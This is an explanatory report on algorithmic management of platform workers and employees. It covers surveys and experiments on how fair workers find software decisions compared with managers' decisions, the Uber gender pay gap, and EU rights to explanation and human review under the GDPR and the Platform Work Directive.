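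Fairness and satisfaction can rise and fall together whether the typical score is high or low, so this link doesn't show that most of the 435 drivers considered Uber fair. It is also unclear which comes first, because a driver who has had a good month may judge the matching more kindly. Bujold, Gaudet and Parent-Rocheleau (2026), in *When Algorithmic Management Plays an Intermediary Role in Worker-Organization Relationships*, propose that judgements about fairness shape trust in the software, which then shapes trust in the company and workers' willingness to give something back. Testing that order would require surveying the same drivers repeatedly, ideally before and after a change in the software.

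### What employees report

For mixed workplaces, the best figures measure strain rather than fairness. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament by De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), uses a 2024 survey of working conditions. In that survey, algorithmic management affected 42.3 per cent of EU workers. The study compares these workers with others in the same country, sector and occupation, and adjusts for differences such as age, education and contract type.

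| | All workers | Difference with algorithmic management |
|---|---|---|
| Experience stress | 23.9% | +6.2 points |
| Say work is bad for their health | 26.9% | +4.8 points |
| Can take an hour off when needed | 67.7% | −6.3 points |
| Have a good work-life balance | 84.1% | −2.4 points |
| Get enough rest between working days | 82.6% | −2.3 points |
| Have autonomy at work | 49.6% | −2.0 points, which could be chance |

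The pattern is consistent with pace and time being employees' main problems, but a nurse can find a shift exhausting and still think the hospital shares out the work fairly. The differences may also have other causes, since firms may be more likely to introduce such software where work is already hectic. De Micheli and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot easily establish cause. The small and uncertain difference in autonomy is surprising, because loss of discretion is one of the most common criticisms of these systems.

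In firms with a formal procedure for contesting the software's decisions, the difference in being able to take an hour off disappeared, but the other differences hardly changed. A plausible reason is that workers can appeal against a refused hour off, but job stress doesn't come from a single decision they could appeal against.

The study's cases support part of the guess about surveillance and pace. Staff in French hospitals report feeling micromanaged. In Sweden, software that scheduled pick-ups and drop-offs left transport workers too little time for food and toilet breaks. But the cases also include complaints about missing explanations, which under that guess would belong to platforms. French unions object that hospital staff cannot see how software divides the workload, and Italian delivery workers are unsure how their employers judge their performance.

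Surveys may understate how many unexplained decisions employees have to complain about. De Micheli and colleagues report that many workers do not know their employer uses algorithmic management tools. An employee who thinks a supervisor wrote the rota will complain about the supervisor rather than the software.

Biased hiring is even harder to find in these surveys, because only employees receive the questionnaire and rejected applicants are not employees. The people interviewed for the study described bias in recruitment as a persistent concern, but the study's example of an applicant who alleges discrimination is hypothetical. The evidence therefore does not show that biased hiring dominates employees' complaints, however common the bias may be.

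The evidence on managers who use software as an excuse is indirect too. De Micheli and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 28 per cent of managers said it was unclear who was responsible when an algorithm's recommendation was wrong. Such confusion would make it easy for managers to blame the software, but their answers do not show how often workers hear that excuse. The study's own five interviews were with representatives of organisations and an academic, not with employees who had complaints.

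### Unequal results without a biased manager

Software could in principle remove the old complaint that a prejudiced boss pays some people less. Uber used the same pay formula for men and women, yet women earned about 7 per cent less, according to Mother Jones' *Without Discrimination, the Gender Pay Gap at Uber Is Only 7 Percent* (2018). Economists found the gap in Uber's records of more than a million American drivers and traced all of it to driving speed, experience and location.

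Speed affects hourly earnings even when pay depends partly on time. Suppose Uber pays $1 a mile plus 20 cents a minute, every trip is ten miles long, and drivers wait ten minutes between trips. One driver averages 30 miles an hour, takes 20 minutes and gets $14. Another averages 25 miles an hour, takes 24 minutes and gets $14.80. The slower driver earns more per trip but less per hour, about $26 compared with $28, because she completes fewer trips. If the app instead offered both drivers a flat $14 per trip, as it might under dynamic pay, her hourly earnings would drop to about $25.

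Drivers earn more with experience because they make better choices. Paul Oyer, one of the economists, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that drivers learn where to go, which rides to refuse and where to pick people up after football games. Men had more experience on average. Location mattered mainly because drivers tend to work near where they live, though safety played a smaller part. The economists did not find that customers' prejudice or a preference for particular hours explained the pay gap.

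They could trace the causes only because they had the company's records. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* examined Chicago drivers' pay by age, race, education, health insurance and time on the platform, but could not trace the causes because it used only public data.

Customers' prejudice can still do harm through ratings, and it does not take many prejudiced customers. If a driver would otherwise average $r$ stars, and a fraction $p$ of passengers give one star out of prejudice, the new average is

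$$r' = (1-p)\,r + p$$

With $r = 4.8$ and $p = 0.05$, the average falls to 4.61. If the platform reviews anyone below 4.7, the driver could lose their whole income because of prejudice from 5 per cent of passengers, even though the other 95 per cent rated the service fairly. If the same 5 per cent refuse to tip, the driver loses only about 5 per cent of tips.

Drivers on Reddit worry that their demographic characteristics affect their ratings. The Uber study does not settle this, because it compared men with women but not, for example, Black drivers with white drivers. A platform could investigate by comparing the ratings that drivers of different races get for similar trips, with similar delays and braking. It would need data on drivers' race, which many companies may prefer not to record.

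De Micheli and colleagues warn that software trained on past data can reproduce existing inequalities, and that evaluation tools seem particularly prone to this. In a mixed workplace, a promotion tool that learns from 20 years of a firm's decisions may copy the preferences of managers who have left.

### Is an unequal result unfair?

Commentators disagreed about what the Uber gap meant. Mother Jones argued that it was surprisingly small. The American gender pay gap was about 19 per cent, so Mother Jones took Uber's 7 per cent to be what remained when an employer had no opportunity to discriminate. In *Uber Has a Gender Earnings Gap but There's a Good Explanation* (2018), the Independent Women's Forum took the result as further evidence against blaming discrimination for pay gaps in general.

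One study is not enough to support either reading. By Mother Jones's own account, outright discrimination usually explains less than a third of the 19 per cent gap. Removing it would leave a gap of about 13 per cent or more, so something else must explain much of the difference between 19 and 7. The article mentions that Uber gave no special reward for long hours. Another likely reason is that the national figure includes men and women in different occupations, whereas everyone in the Uber study was a driver. Evidence that one formula ignores sex also doesn't show that managers elsewhere do. In other platform work, researchers have found women earning 37 per cent less than men after allowing for occupation, experience, hours and customer feedback, perhaps because women ask for lower fees.

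The argument that Uber's gender pay gap is fair is procedural. Everyone worked under the same published rule, and a driver who completes more trips serves more passengers. Paying women more for the same trip would be unfair to individual men, including those who drive slowly.

The case against it is based on why drivers differ. A woman who avoids a profitable area at night because she fears assault earns less as a result of other people's behaviour. Someone with young children may gain experience more slowly. Speed is also a doubtful measure of merit, since faster driving can endanger passengers and pedestrians, and the company chose a pay formula that rewards it.

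The causes of the pay gap therefore call for different responses. Higher pay for knowing the city is easy to defend, unlike higher pay for speeding. Better protection at night would address the safety problem without changing the pay formula. Oyer asked whether Uber should try to close the gap at the risk of inconveniencing riders and drivers. Some measures, such as sharing experienced drivers' knowledge of good locations with new drivers, might not harm passengers, though the experienced drivers would lose part of their advantage.

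Similar disputes arise over how jobs are allocated. Some workers interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* said that the app gives more work and higher payouts to people who work longer hours. Even if a platform applies such a rule identically to everyone, it will favour those without children or other duties at home. The study also notes that a platform may consider it fair to assign any job within five kilometres, while workers disagree. The software treats five kilometres of city traffic the same as five kilometres of empty road, although the trip through traffic takes longer and the courier earns nothing extra for the delay.

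### Asking both groups the same questions

Few researchers have asked platform workers and employees identical questions. Röttgen (2025) and four colleagues in Germany came close, using eleven statements about how far software directs, schedules and monitors people and gives them feedback. On a scale from 1 to 5, 335 workers on a microwork site gave higher average ratings than 273 employees from many occupations for all four functions. The gap was widest for feedback (2.37 against 1.36) and directing (3.35 against 2.35).

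The microworkers also reported more monitoring than the employees did, with an average of 1.98 against 1.47. So if employees complain more about surveillance, it is probably not because software monitors them more. In a separate group of 297 microworkers, warehouse workers and couriers, monitoring was the function most closely associated with a fast work pace and with irritation, which the researchers used to measure mental strain. Complaints about surveillance and pace should therefore be common among platform workers too.

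*Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) suggests why employees might object to monitoring more than platform workers do, even when they are monitored less. Platform workers generally expect close tracking as part of the business, whereas employees are used to some privacy, due process and collective protection, and notice when software erodes them. A ride-hailing driver knows that the app needs a location to find passengers, but an accountant may see no need for an employer to start recording keystrokes.

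This argument is persuasive, and it makes complaints a poor measure of how badly a system treats people. Tran cites research in which younger online workers were more satisfied than older ones, including with their pay, possibly because they expected less or had fewer alternatives. Similarly, platform workers could tolerate treatment that employees would take to their union.

Röttgen's questionnaire cannot show which complaints dominate because it deliberately leaves out pay and discipline, as the theory behind it concerns how software takes over the steps of a task. An older questionnaire, from *Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire* by Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues, has 20 statements, including some on pay, monitoring, goal setting, scheduling and performance ratings. Its developers tested it on 1,332 people, all gig workers. Röttgen's team later gave a German translation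 to 100 warehouse workers, whose answers correlated strongly with those on the newer questionnaire, so the older one seems usable in both gig work and warehouses.

Both instruments measure how much software manages people, not whether they find it fair. A worker could get the maximum score because an algorithm sets all of their pay, and still be happy with it. Respect is the largest gap in the evidence from platforms. The Reddit themes had no category for it, the Australian statements did not mention it, and the Uber surveys focused on outcomes and processes. Respect may therefore be missing from lists of platform workers' main complaints only because researchers did not ask about it.

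In a better comparison, researchers would ask drivers and warehouse workers to rate all nine complaints in the first table and then name the one that matters most to them. The researchers would also have to include drivers who have lost their accounts and rejected job applicants. Otherwise the results would again leave out the people with the strongest grievances about deactivation and hiring.

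## Do workers judge an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a manager's?

Unlike surveys of drivers and employees, experiments can separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of the job. Researchers give two groups the same decision, but tell one that a manager made it and the other that software did. If the groups rate its fairness differently, the reason must be what they believe about the decision-maker. In these experiments, people do not always consider algorithms less fair than managers. They tend to object to software when a decision seems to need human judgement, and to prefer it when they suspect managers of having favourites.

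### Reduced to a number

Lee, who had led the 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers, ran an early experiment on this question in September 2016 and reported it in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018). The 228 participants, Americans recruited online, each read a short story about a decision at work and rated the decision's fairness from 1 to 7.

| Decision in the story | Made by a manager | Made by an algorithm |
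|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling in a café worker at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those for hiring and evaluation are large. Lee had predicted the opposite for these two, expecting people to welcome a decision-maker without personal biases. Participants saw software as impartial, but many doubted that it could recognise a good applicant or understand a conversation. One said of the applicant, "He could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases." In the café story, most people disliked the short notice, whether it came from a manager or an algorithm.

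Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, developed this into a theory. They argue that people feel an algorithm reduces them to numbers and ignores their circumstances. In one experiment, 199 people read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. Participants thought an algorithm would consider more factors than managers would (about 7.5 compared with 6) but give less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude. This second belief largely explained why they rated the algorithm as less fair.

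Newman and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,654 employees of a private university, who read about a possible new policy for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Employees who read that an algorithm would decide rated the policy's fairness at 3.35 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.52 for those who read that a human team would. If one employee were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the human team would give the higher rating only about 53 per cent of the time. Emphasising measurable things such as hours worked lowered ratings more than using an algorithm did, whether software or people applied the policy. People may therefore object to algorithms partly because of crude measures, which human managers use too.

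These findings are partly out of date. In 2016 it was reasonable to doubt that a computer could judge the tone of a phone call, but current language models can follow a long conversation and write a detailed assessment of it. Most of the participants were also only imagining the decision and had nothing at stake. Later experiments had participants do actual work, and some produced the opposite result.

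### When workers trust the machine more

In 2019 the Chinese retailer Alibaba let researchers into one of its warehouses for 15 days. Pickers there collect goods from a list of about 20 items, then get another list. Some lists involve heavier goods or longer walks, so the assignments matter. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the researchers randomly divided 50 pickers into two groups. A person handed each list to the first group, while the second scanned a bar code and received theirs on a device. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, but the first group had reason to think the person handing them out was choosing who got which.

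In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) found that the pickers who got their lists from the machine considered the process much fairer. The gap was about one standard deviation, so a randomly chosen picker from the machine group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about three times in four. The machine group also worked 15.56 to 17.86 per cent more efficiently, and the effect lasted beyond the first day.

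Fifty workers is a small sample, although a second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results. The comparison may also overstate the machine's benefit. Before the experiment, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table, so nobody seemed to be choosing for them. Having a person hand out the lists may have made the first group suspicious and slowed it down, which would explain some of the 16 to 18 per cent difference.

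Bing Bai, who led the research, told McGill Delve in *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* that warehouse workers value algorithms in settings where they care most about equal treatment. Efficiency rose most among pickers who said they were especially sensitive to fairness. This fits the idea that these pickers were reacting to possible favouritism, since a picker who does not mind who gets the light lists has little reason to prefer an algorithm.

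Assigning lists is a mechanical task, so the Alibaba result does not contradict Lee's. *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) is harder to reconcile with Lee's result, because it reports an experiment on performance evaluation, where Lee found the greatest distrust. Employees at a real company considered AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. However, the evaluations were structured and relied on large amounts of data, which probably made them seem more like measurement than judgement.

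Qin and colleagues also found that the performance gap between employees evaluated by managers and those evaluated by AI was smaller when employees saw their manager as fair. Being seen as fair helped more than being seen as accurate. So even if AI evaluation helps employees on average, it could benefit those with bad managers and hurt those with good ones.

### Lower pay without complaint

In the Alibaba experiment, only the apparent decision-maker changed. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built two working AI managers that set people's pay, so the decisions could change too.

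The researchers created a workplace in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The 382 workers, all Minecraft players, spent three ten-minute rounds trying to make an iron pickaxe. A manager watched each of them through a figure on the screen and rated them after every round as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player. A beginner rating earned nothing, an intermediate rating earned 20 cents, and an advanced rating earned 50 cents. Before starting, the workers had rated themselves on the same scale.

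The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a human player who had done well in training. The second was a human player who saw an AI's recommendation before giving each rating. The third was that AI itself, which applied rules written by people about how quickly a worker should progress towards the pickaxe. The fourth was a different AI, trained on ratings that online workers had given to videos of people playing.

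| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI using rules | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on videos | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

After each round, workers answered six questions about how fair the rating and the procedure were. Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40 per cent less than those with a human manager, but gave almost identical fairness scores and showed no clear loss of motivation. Under the AI trained on videos, pay was about 60 per cent lower, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell.

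Workers with either AI saw the same robot figure and label, so the word "AI" cannot explain why only one AI caused discontent. Dong and colleagues suggest that the second AI's cuts were too severe, that its ratings followed a stranger logic, or both. Severity seems likely to be part of the reason, because almost half of the second AI's ratings were "beginner", which left the worker with nothing for that round, whereas the rule-based AI nearly always paid 20 cents.

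Perceived fairness depended heavily on whether a human manager's rating matched the worker's self-rating, but this link was roughly half as strong when the rule-based AI gave the rating. Dong and colleagues think people can take a low rating from a person as disrespect, but are less likely to see intention behind a low rating from a machine. That is plausible, though the experiment did not directly measure whether workers felt disrespected.

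The group with advised human managers is the closest to a mixed workplace. These workers didn't know that an AI was advising their managers. The advice led managers to give the top rating less often, and workers reacted to disappointing ratings much as they did under an unadvised human. Their average fairness score was also lower, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Workers may therefore blame a supervisor for passing on a harsh score from software, when they might not complain if the software gave them the same score directly.

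Employees who know that their supervisor uses software might react differently, but the only evidence here comes from people imagining such a process. Newman and colleagues found that people's judgments of fairness depended on whether the human or the algorithm had the main say. A human free to consult an algorithm seemed about as fair as a human deciding alone, while an algorithm whose results a human could adjust by 10 per cent seemed about as unfair as an algorithm alone.

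Dong and colleagues describe their main result as a warning about "silent exploitation". The experiment had no independent standard of good performance, so nobody knows what the correct pay would have been. If each worker had got the rating they gave themselves, average pay would have been about 28 cents, so the human managers may have been slightly generous. But the researchers assigned workers to managers at random, so people of similar ability earned much less under the AI for the same task.

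The stakes were also small. Every worker got $7.80 for taking part, whatever their ratings. Over three rounds, workers earned about 33 cents less under the rule-based AI than under a human manager, which is 40 per cent of the bonus but about 4 per cent of total earnings. Someone who isn't bothered by this loss in a game might not accept the same percentage cut in the income they live on.

Dong and colleagues mention other limits. The workers were young, averaging 26, and 70 per cent were male. They worked for only about 40 minutes and could not talk to their managers or to each other, so they could not compare pay or organise as the couriers in Delhi did. The finding of equal fairness is also imprecise, because the data are compatible with a drop in fairness under the rule-based AI as large as the one in the advised-human group.

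### How people work for an AI evaluator

People may work differently when they know that software will judge their work, even if they do not complain. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write messages encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some that a group of people would evaluate the messages, and others that an AI would. Unpaid volunteers rated the AI lower than the human evaluators on a scale from 0 to 10, by about 0.7 points for fairness and 1.1 points for ability to find the most effective messages.

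Volunteers who cared less about food shortages spent 36 to 40 seconds less on a message for the AI than on one for people, a drop of 12 to 14 per cent. Those who cared more spent as long writing for the AI as for people. Paying for good messages made volunteers work longer but did not remove the gap. Volunteers who were told, truthfully, that the AI had instructions to look for sympathetic, moving and relatable writing believed this, but they did not think the AI was any fairer or work any harder.

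Doubts about the AI's competence explained about a quarter of the lost writing time, more than doubts about its fairness did. It makes sense to put less effort into a good message if the judge may not recognise one. Most of the reduction remains unexplained. The experiment shows that the distrust Lee found in 2016 persists with language models, at least for work that appeals to people's feelings, though the gap in perceived fairness is much smaller than in Lee's study.

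Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found that people worked differently when they expected an AI to judge the result. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures, with an extra dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent. Half expected a graduate student to judge their captions and half expected ChatGPT to do it. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and spent less time on each. They also pasted in text for 20 per cent of their captions, about twice as often as the others, which suggests that more of them used outside help.

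For captions of the same length, both human graders and ChatGPT gave lower marks to those written for ChatGPT to evaluate. But the captions written for ChatGPT were longer, and the human graders liked long captions, so before adjusting for length they gave that group slightly higher marks, 5.07 out of 9 compared with 4.97. Whether AI evaluation made the work worse may therefore depend on whether an employer wants detail or careful writing.

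People also got less pleasure from doing well when ChatGPT judged them. Asked how happy a high score made them, regardless of the money, they averaged 4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for those with a human judge. Almog and colleagues suggest that human approval is a reward in itself, which could explain why people worked more carefully for a human judge. Firms would still have a strong financial reason to use AI. Grading every caption by AI cost $11.67 and a day of programming, while three graduate students charged $6,480.

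Effort can fall even when workers see no difference in fairness. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants played workers and managers. In one version, the manager saw a worker's performance and then decided whether to award a bonus. In the other, the manager set the performance required for a bonus beforehand, and an automatic process applied it. Workers chose lower performance under the automatic process, although they considered both versions equally fair and trustworthy.

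The workers did expect the two versions to require different performance levels, and Strobel thinks this explains the drop better than fairness does. They chose a performance level from a list and did no real task, so the result may not apply to tiring or interesting work. The result also concerns rules fixed in advance, which a human manager could apply just as strictly as software.

Workers' guesses about what software scores highly can also affect how they present themselves. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people emphasise their analytical side and play down intuition and emotion when they expect AI to assess them. An applicant for a care job who guesses wrongly might hide the qualities the employer wants.

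### Does it help to explain the system?

Drivers on Reddit complained about transparency more than anything else. *Transparency Fallacy* (2025) tested whether explaining an algorithm makes a platform seem fairer, using a mock platform that appeared to assign short surveys by algorithm. The researchers divided 234 participants into four groups. One saw only the available tasks. Another also saw how many points each task earned and how long it would take. A third saw the tasks and a notice about how the algorithm matched and monitored workers, and the last group got both kinds of information. Participants then rated fairness from 1 to 5.

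| Information shown | Distributive fairness | Informational fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.48 | 3.17 |
| Points and time for each task | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| How the algorithm works | 3.44 | 3.19 |
| Both | 3.90 | 3.61 |

Showing the points and times made the rewards seem fairer. Explaining the algorithm made people feel better informed only when they could also see the rewards. That improvement is uncertain, because a test of all four groups together found no reliable difference in informational fairness.

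One likely reason is that people can use the first kind of information. If workers know they can earn 12 points for a four-minute task or 15 for a ten-minute one, they can see which is the better deal. A general description of how software matches people to tasks doesn't help them choose between tasks.

The platform had no real algorithm, and nobody on it lost an account or missed out on a good job. A general notice does not tell a particular driver why Uber suspended him. Showing workers the rewards could also backfire if the rewards are poor, though it might reassure those who imagine something worse, as the Colorado drivers did about Uber's share of their fares.

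Newman and colleagues found that explaining the criteria for an evaluation made it seem fairer when the evaluator was a person, but not when it was an algorithm. They told 213 students that they were about to record a video interview that could lead to job opportunities, and gave some of them the exact criteria, such as past accomplishments and tone of voice. The students seem to have doubted that software could use the criteria properly, as did the volunteers writing for the food bank. If so, evidence that the software judges people well should persuade them more than a list of its criteria.

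### Why the results differ

The type of task explains much of the disagreement. People accept software that hands out similar jobs or processes figures, but distrust it when it reads a personal statement or an emotional appeal. Uber drivers' judgements of fairness also depended partly on whether they thought a decision called for mechanical or human skills. People can mistake a task that needs human skills for a mechanical one, or the reverse. In Peru, managers assigned legal cases better than software did, though many people would probably call that task mechanical.

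People also compare the algorithm with the manager they would otherwise expect. For an Alibaba picker, that was someone who might give friends the easy lists, whereas Lee's participants mostly imagined a qualified manager doing the job. An algorithm loses its advantage over a biased manager if it seems biased too. In experiments cited by Strobel, workers chose a hiring algorithm more often when they knew it ignored gender.

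Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, compared the two main kinds of earlier research and found that people reacting to made-up stories about AI managers are usually more negative than people describing workplaces that already use such software. People reacting to stories may underestimate how quickly they would adapt, rely on hostile news coverage, or answer an easier question, such as whether they would like to change managers now.

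Surveys of workers who already have an algorithm as their manager may get overly positive answers, because those who hated it may have left and those who stayed may fear that the company will read their answers. To avoid both problems, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan hired 504 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a microwork site, and gave them either human or AI management. They found no significant difference between the two groups in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or commitment.

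*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, reports that people surveyed for the same project strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. It also cites evidence that people feel they have lower status under an algorithm because they take it as a sign that their work is simple. A worker could feel disrespected in this way while considering every pay decision correct. Not all the negative results come from imagined situations, though. The food-bank volunteers were doing a real task when they cut their effort, even if they had not yet received the AI's verdict.

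The stakes also vary by task. A picker who gets a bad list will soon get a new one, while a rejected applicant may lose a year's income. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each system had a stated rate of wrongly rejecting qualified applicants, and could include a human decision, an explanation, or a right to have a person reconsider a rejection.

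Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human was involved in the decision. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent had about the same effect, so they were willing to accept considerably more error in return for human involvement. A right to reconsideration raised the probability by 16 points and an explanation by 13.

The job seekers seemed to value reconsideration for more than correcting mistakes. If it reversed half of all wrongful rejections, it would help 15 of every 100 qualified applicants when the error rate was 30 per cent, but only five when the rate was 10 per cent. People who cared only about corrections should therefore value it about three times as much at the higher rate, but the job seekers valued it about equally at both. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value the procedure partly for its own sake. Participants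 may also not have done this arithmetic, and nobody had told them how often reconsideration succeeded.

Participants made these choices on a screen, so the results may exaggerate how much people want a human to decide, as Lee's stories may. People do not always prefer a human when the stakes are high. Strobel describes a laboratory experiment in which workers reacted worse to dismissal by a person than by an algorithm. As suggested for the Minecraft workers, losing a job may feel more like an insult when a person has chosen to end it. No experiment has varied the task, the stakes and the expected bias together among people doing real work, so it is unclear which matters most.

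### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

The Alibaba pickers' opinions about fairness did not reflect any difference in how the warehouse shared out the work. McGill Delve explains that the benefit came from workers' belief in the algorithm, not from fairer assignments. The pickers could see who handed them a list, but not everyone else's lists. When workers cannot check the results, it is reasonable for them to prefer a process that leaves less room for favouritism.

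The same belief can keep workers from challenging a process that treats them badly. In Minecraft, the rule-based AI's reputation for objectivity may have made people less likely to question their ratings. The Alibaba pickers earned an hourly wage, so unless the company later raised it, they did about a sixth more work for the same pay. Although they considered the process fairer, a union might reasonably ask for a share of the gain.

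Workers can't easily detect unfair pay from their own experience, because their earnings vary so much from day to day. Suppose a courier's daily earnings typically vary by £20 around their average, and the app starts giving half of the platform's couriers jobs worth £5 a day less. After 16 working days, an affected courier's average could still be up to about £10 above or below its usual level by chance. That range would take about 64 working days to narrow to £5, and even then the season or the number of new recruits might be the cause of a drop.

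The company could find the same difference in a day. With 500 couriers in each group, chance would typically shift the gap between the two averages by only about £1.26, so a £5 gap would stand out. The couriers could do the same calculation if they pooled their records, as the British drivers did for the Oxford audit. Without pooled records, most of them would have no particular reason to feel unfairly treated.

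Workers can also feel unfairly treated when they are not. For example, a driver may wrongly suspect a penalty when the app gives a nearby job to someone else to shorten the total wait. Making the software seem more impartial or giving it a friendlier voice might end the complaint, whether or not it was justified. The company would learn more about whether it was justified by comparing what similar workers receive for similar work.

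Those records would settle many questions about pay and how jobs are allocated, but they would not show whether a worker felt humiliated by a selfie check or had a real chance to be heard. Workers' own accounts are the main evidence on these points. A platform could be underpaying drivers who report high satisfaction, or paying them fairly and still treating them with contempt.

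## What rights to an explanation and a human review do workers have, and do they work?

A courier who suspects that an app has underpaid or wrongly suspended her usually needs the company's records to prove it, and may need the law to get them. Workers in the EU have unusually strong rights on paper. Data protection law lets them demand their data and challenge decisions that software makes alone. A newer directive gives platform workers more rights, but most EU countries have not yet put it into national law. A global treaty on platform work is not yet in force either.

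### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects self-employed couriers, employed nurses and job applicants. They can all make a data access request, which the company must normally answer within a month, or three months if the request is complex. When software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, they can also give their side of events, contest the decision and demand that a person at the company intervene. Companies may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract.

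In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because another firm's software had rated her credit as too weak. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

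When software suspends a driver for fraud, the equivalent would be to tell the driver which trips looked suspicious and why, and perhaps how many fewer such trips would have kept the account open.

The court also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

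The main weakness of the rules on automated decisions is that they apply only when software decides alone. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that a decision may fall outside these rules if a human took part, even one who leaned heavily on the software's recommendation. Companies therefore have a reason to add a reviewer, but not necessarily to make sure the review is careful. The Amsterdam appeal court dealt with this by asking what Uber's reviewers had actually done, but the drivers had to go to court to find out.

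### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Union's directive closes this gap for people who work through platforms. Its rules on explanations apply to decisions that software makes or supports, including those about access to jobs and the price of each job. Most of its rules on algorithms cover the self-employed as well as employees.

Some uses of data are banned outright, from the start of recruitment. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while workers are neither working nor offering to work. An app could no longer track a courier who had logged off. Platforms also may not infer a worker's ethnic origin, health, migration status or union membership, or predict whether someone will join a strike. They may still predict whether a courier will accept a job, although some of the courier's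 recorded refusals could be due to a strike.

Workers have a right to information about the system before anything goes wrong. By the first working day, a platform must explain in plain language what it monitors, the main factors in its automated decisions, how much each factor counts, and the grounds on which it closes accounts or refuses to pay. It must update workers before making changes that affect their working conditions. Union representatives get a more detailed version, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay a reasonable amount for an expert to help them understand it.

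Under the European Union's directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The directive's preamble defines a restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to jobs. Read broadly, this definition might require a person to approve moving a rule-breaking courier to the back of the queue. Courts are much less likely to treat every low score in a dispatch formula as a restriction.

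The platform must give the worker written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. The platform must also provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss decisions. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a specific written reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it cannot.

The directive's deadlines can conflict. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, the platform must reply by 24 March. But the directive also requires the platform to correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, which would be 15 March if the two weeks run from the suspension. National laws could settle which date applies.

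The right to a review also has an exception for self-employed people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online marketplaces, broadly those who sell their own services to consumers through a platform. That regulation gives them notice before termination and access to a complaints system. However, ProMarket's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed abolishing it. Unless lawmakers also amend the directive, some freelancers could lose the old protection without gaining the new one. They would still have the right to a human decision on suspensions, because the exception covers only explanations and reviews.

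### The presumption of employment

The directive also makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The facts can include how its software organises the work. This shifts the burden of proof to the platform, which has the evidence because it knows how its algorithms work, unlike the workers.

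The presumption of employment applies to couriers only if someone shows that the platform controls them. Each country also applies its own definition of employment, so couriers on the same app could be employees in one country and contractors in another. The presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026, and countries need not apply it in tax or social security cases.

Employment status still matters, because a courier without it may get a good explanation for a suspension that the platform was entitled to impose.

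### Four countries on time

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian account of the same findings. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive.

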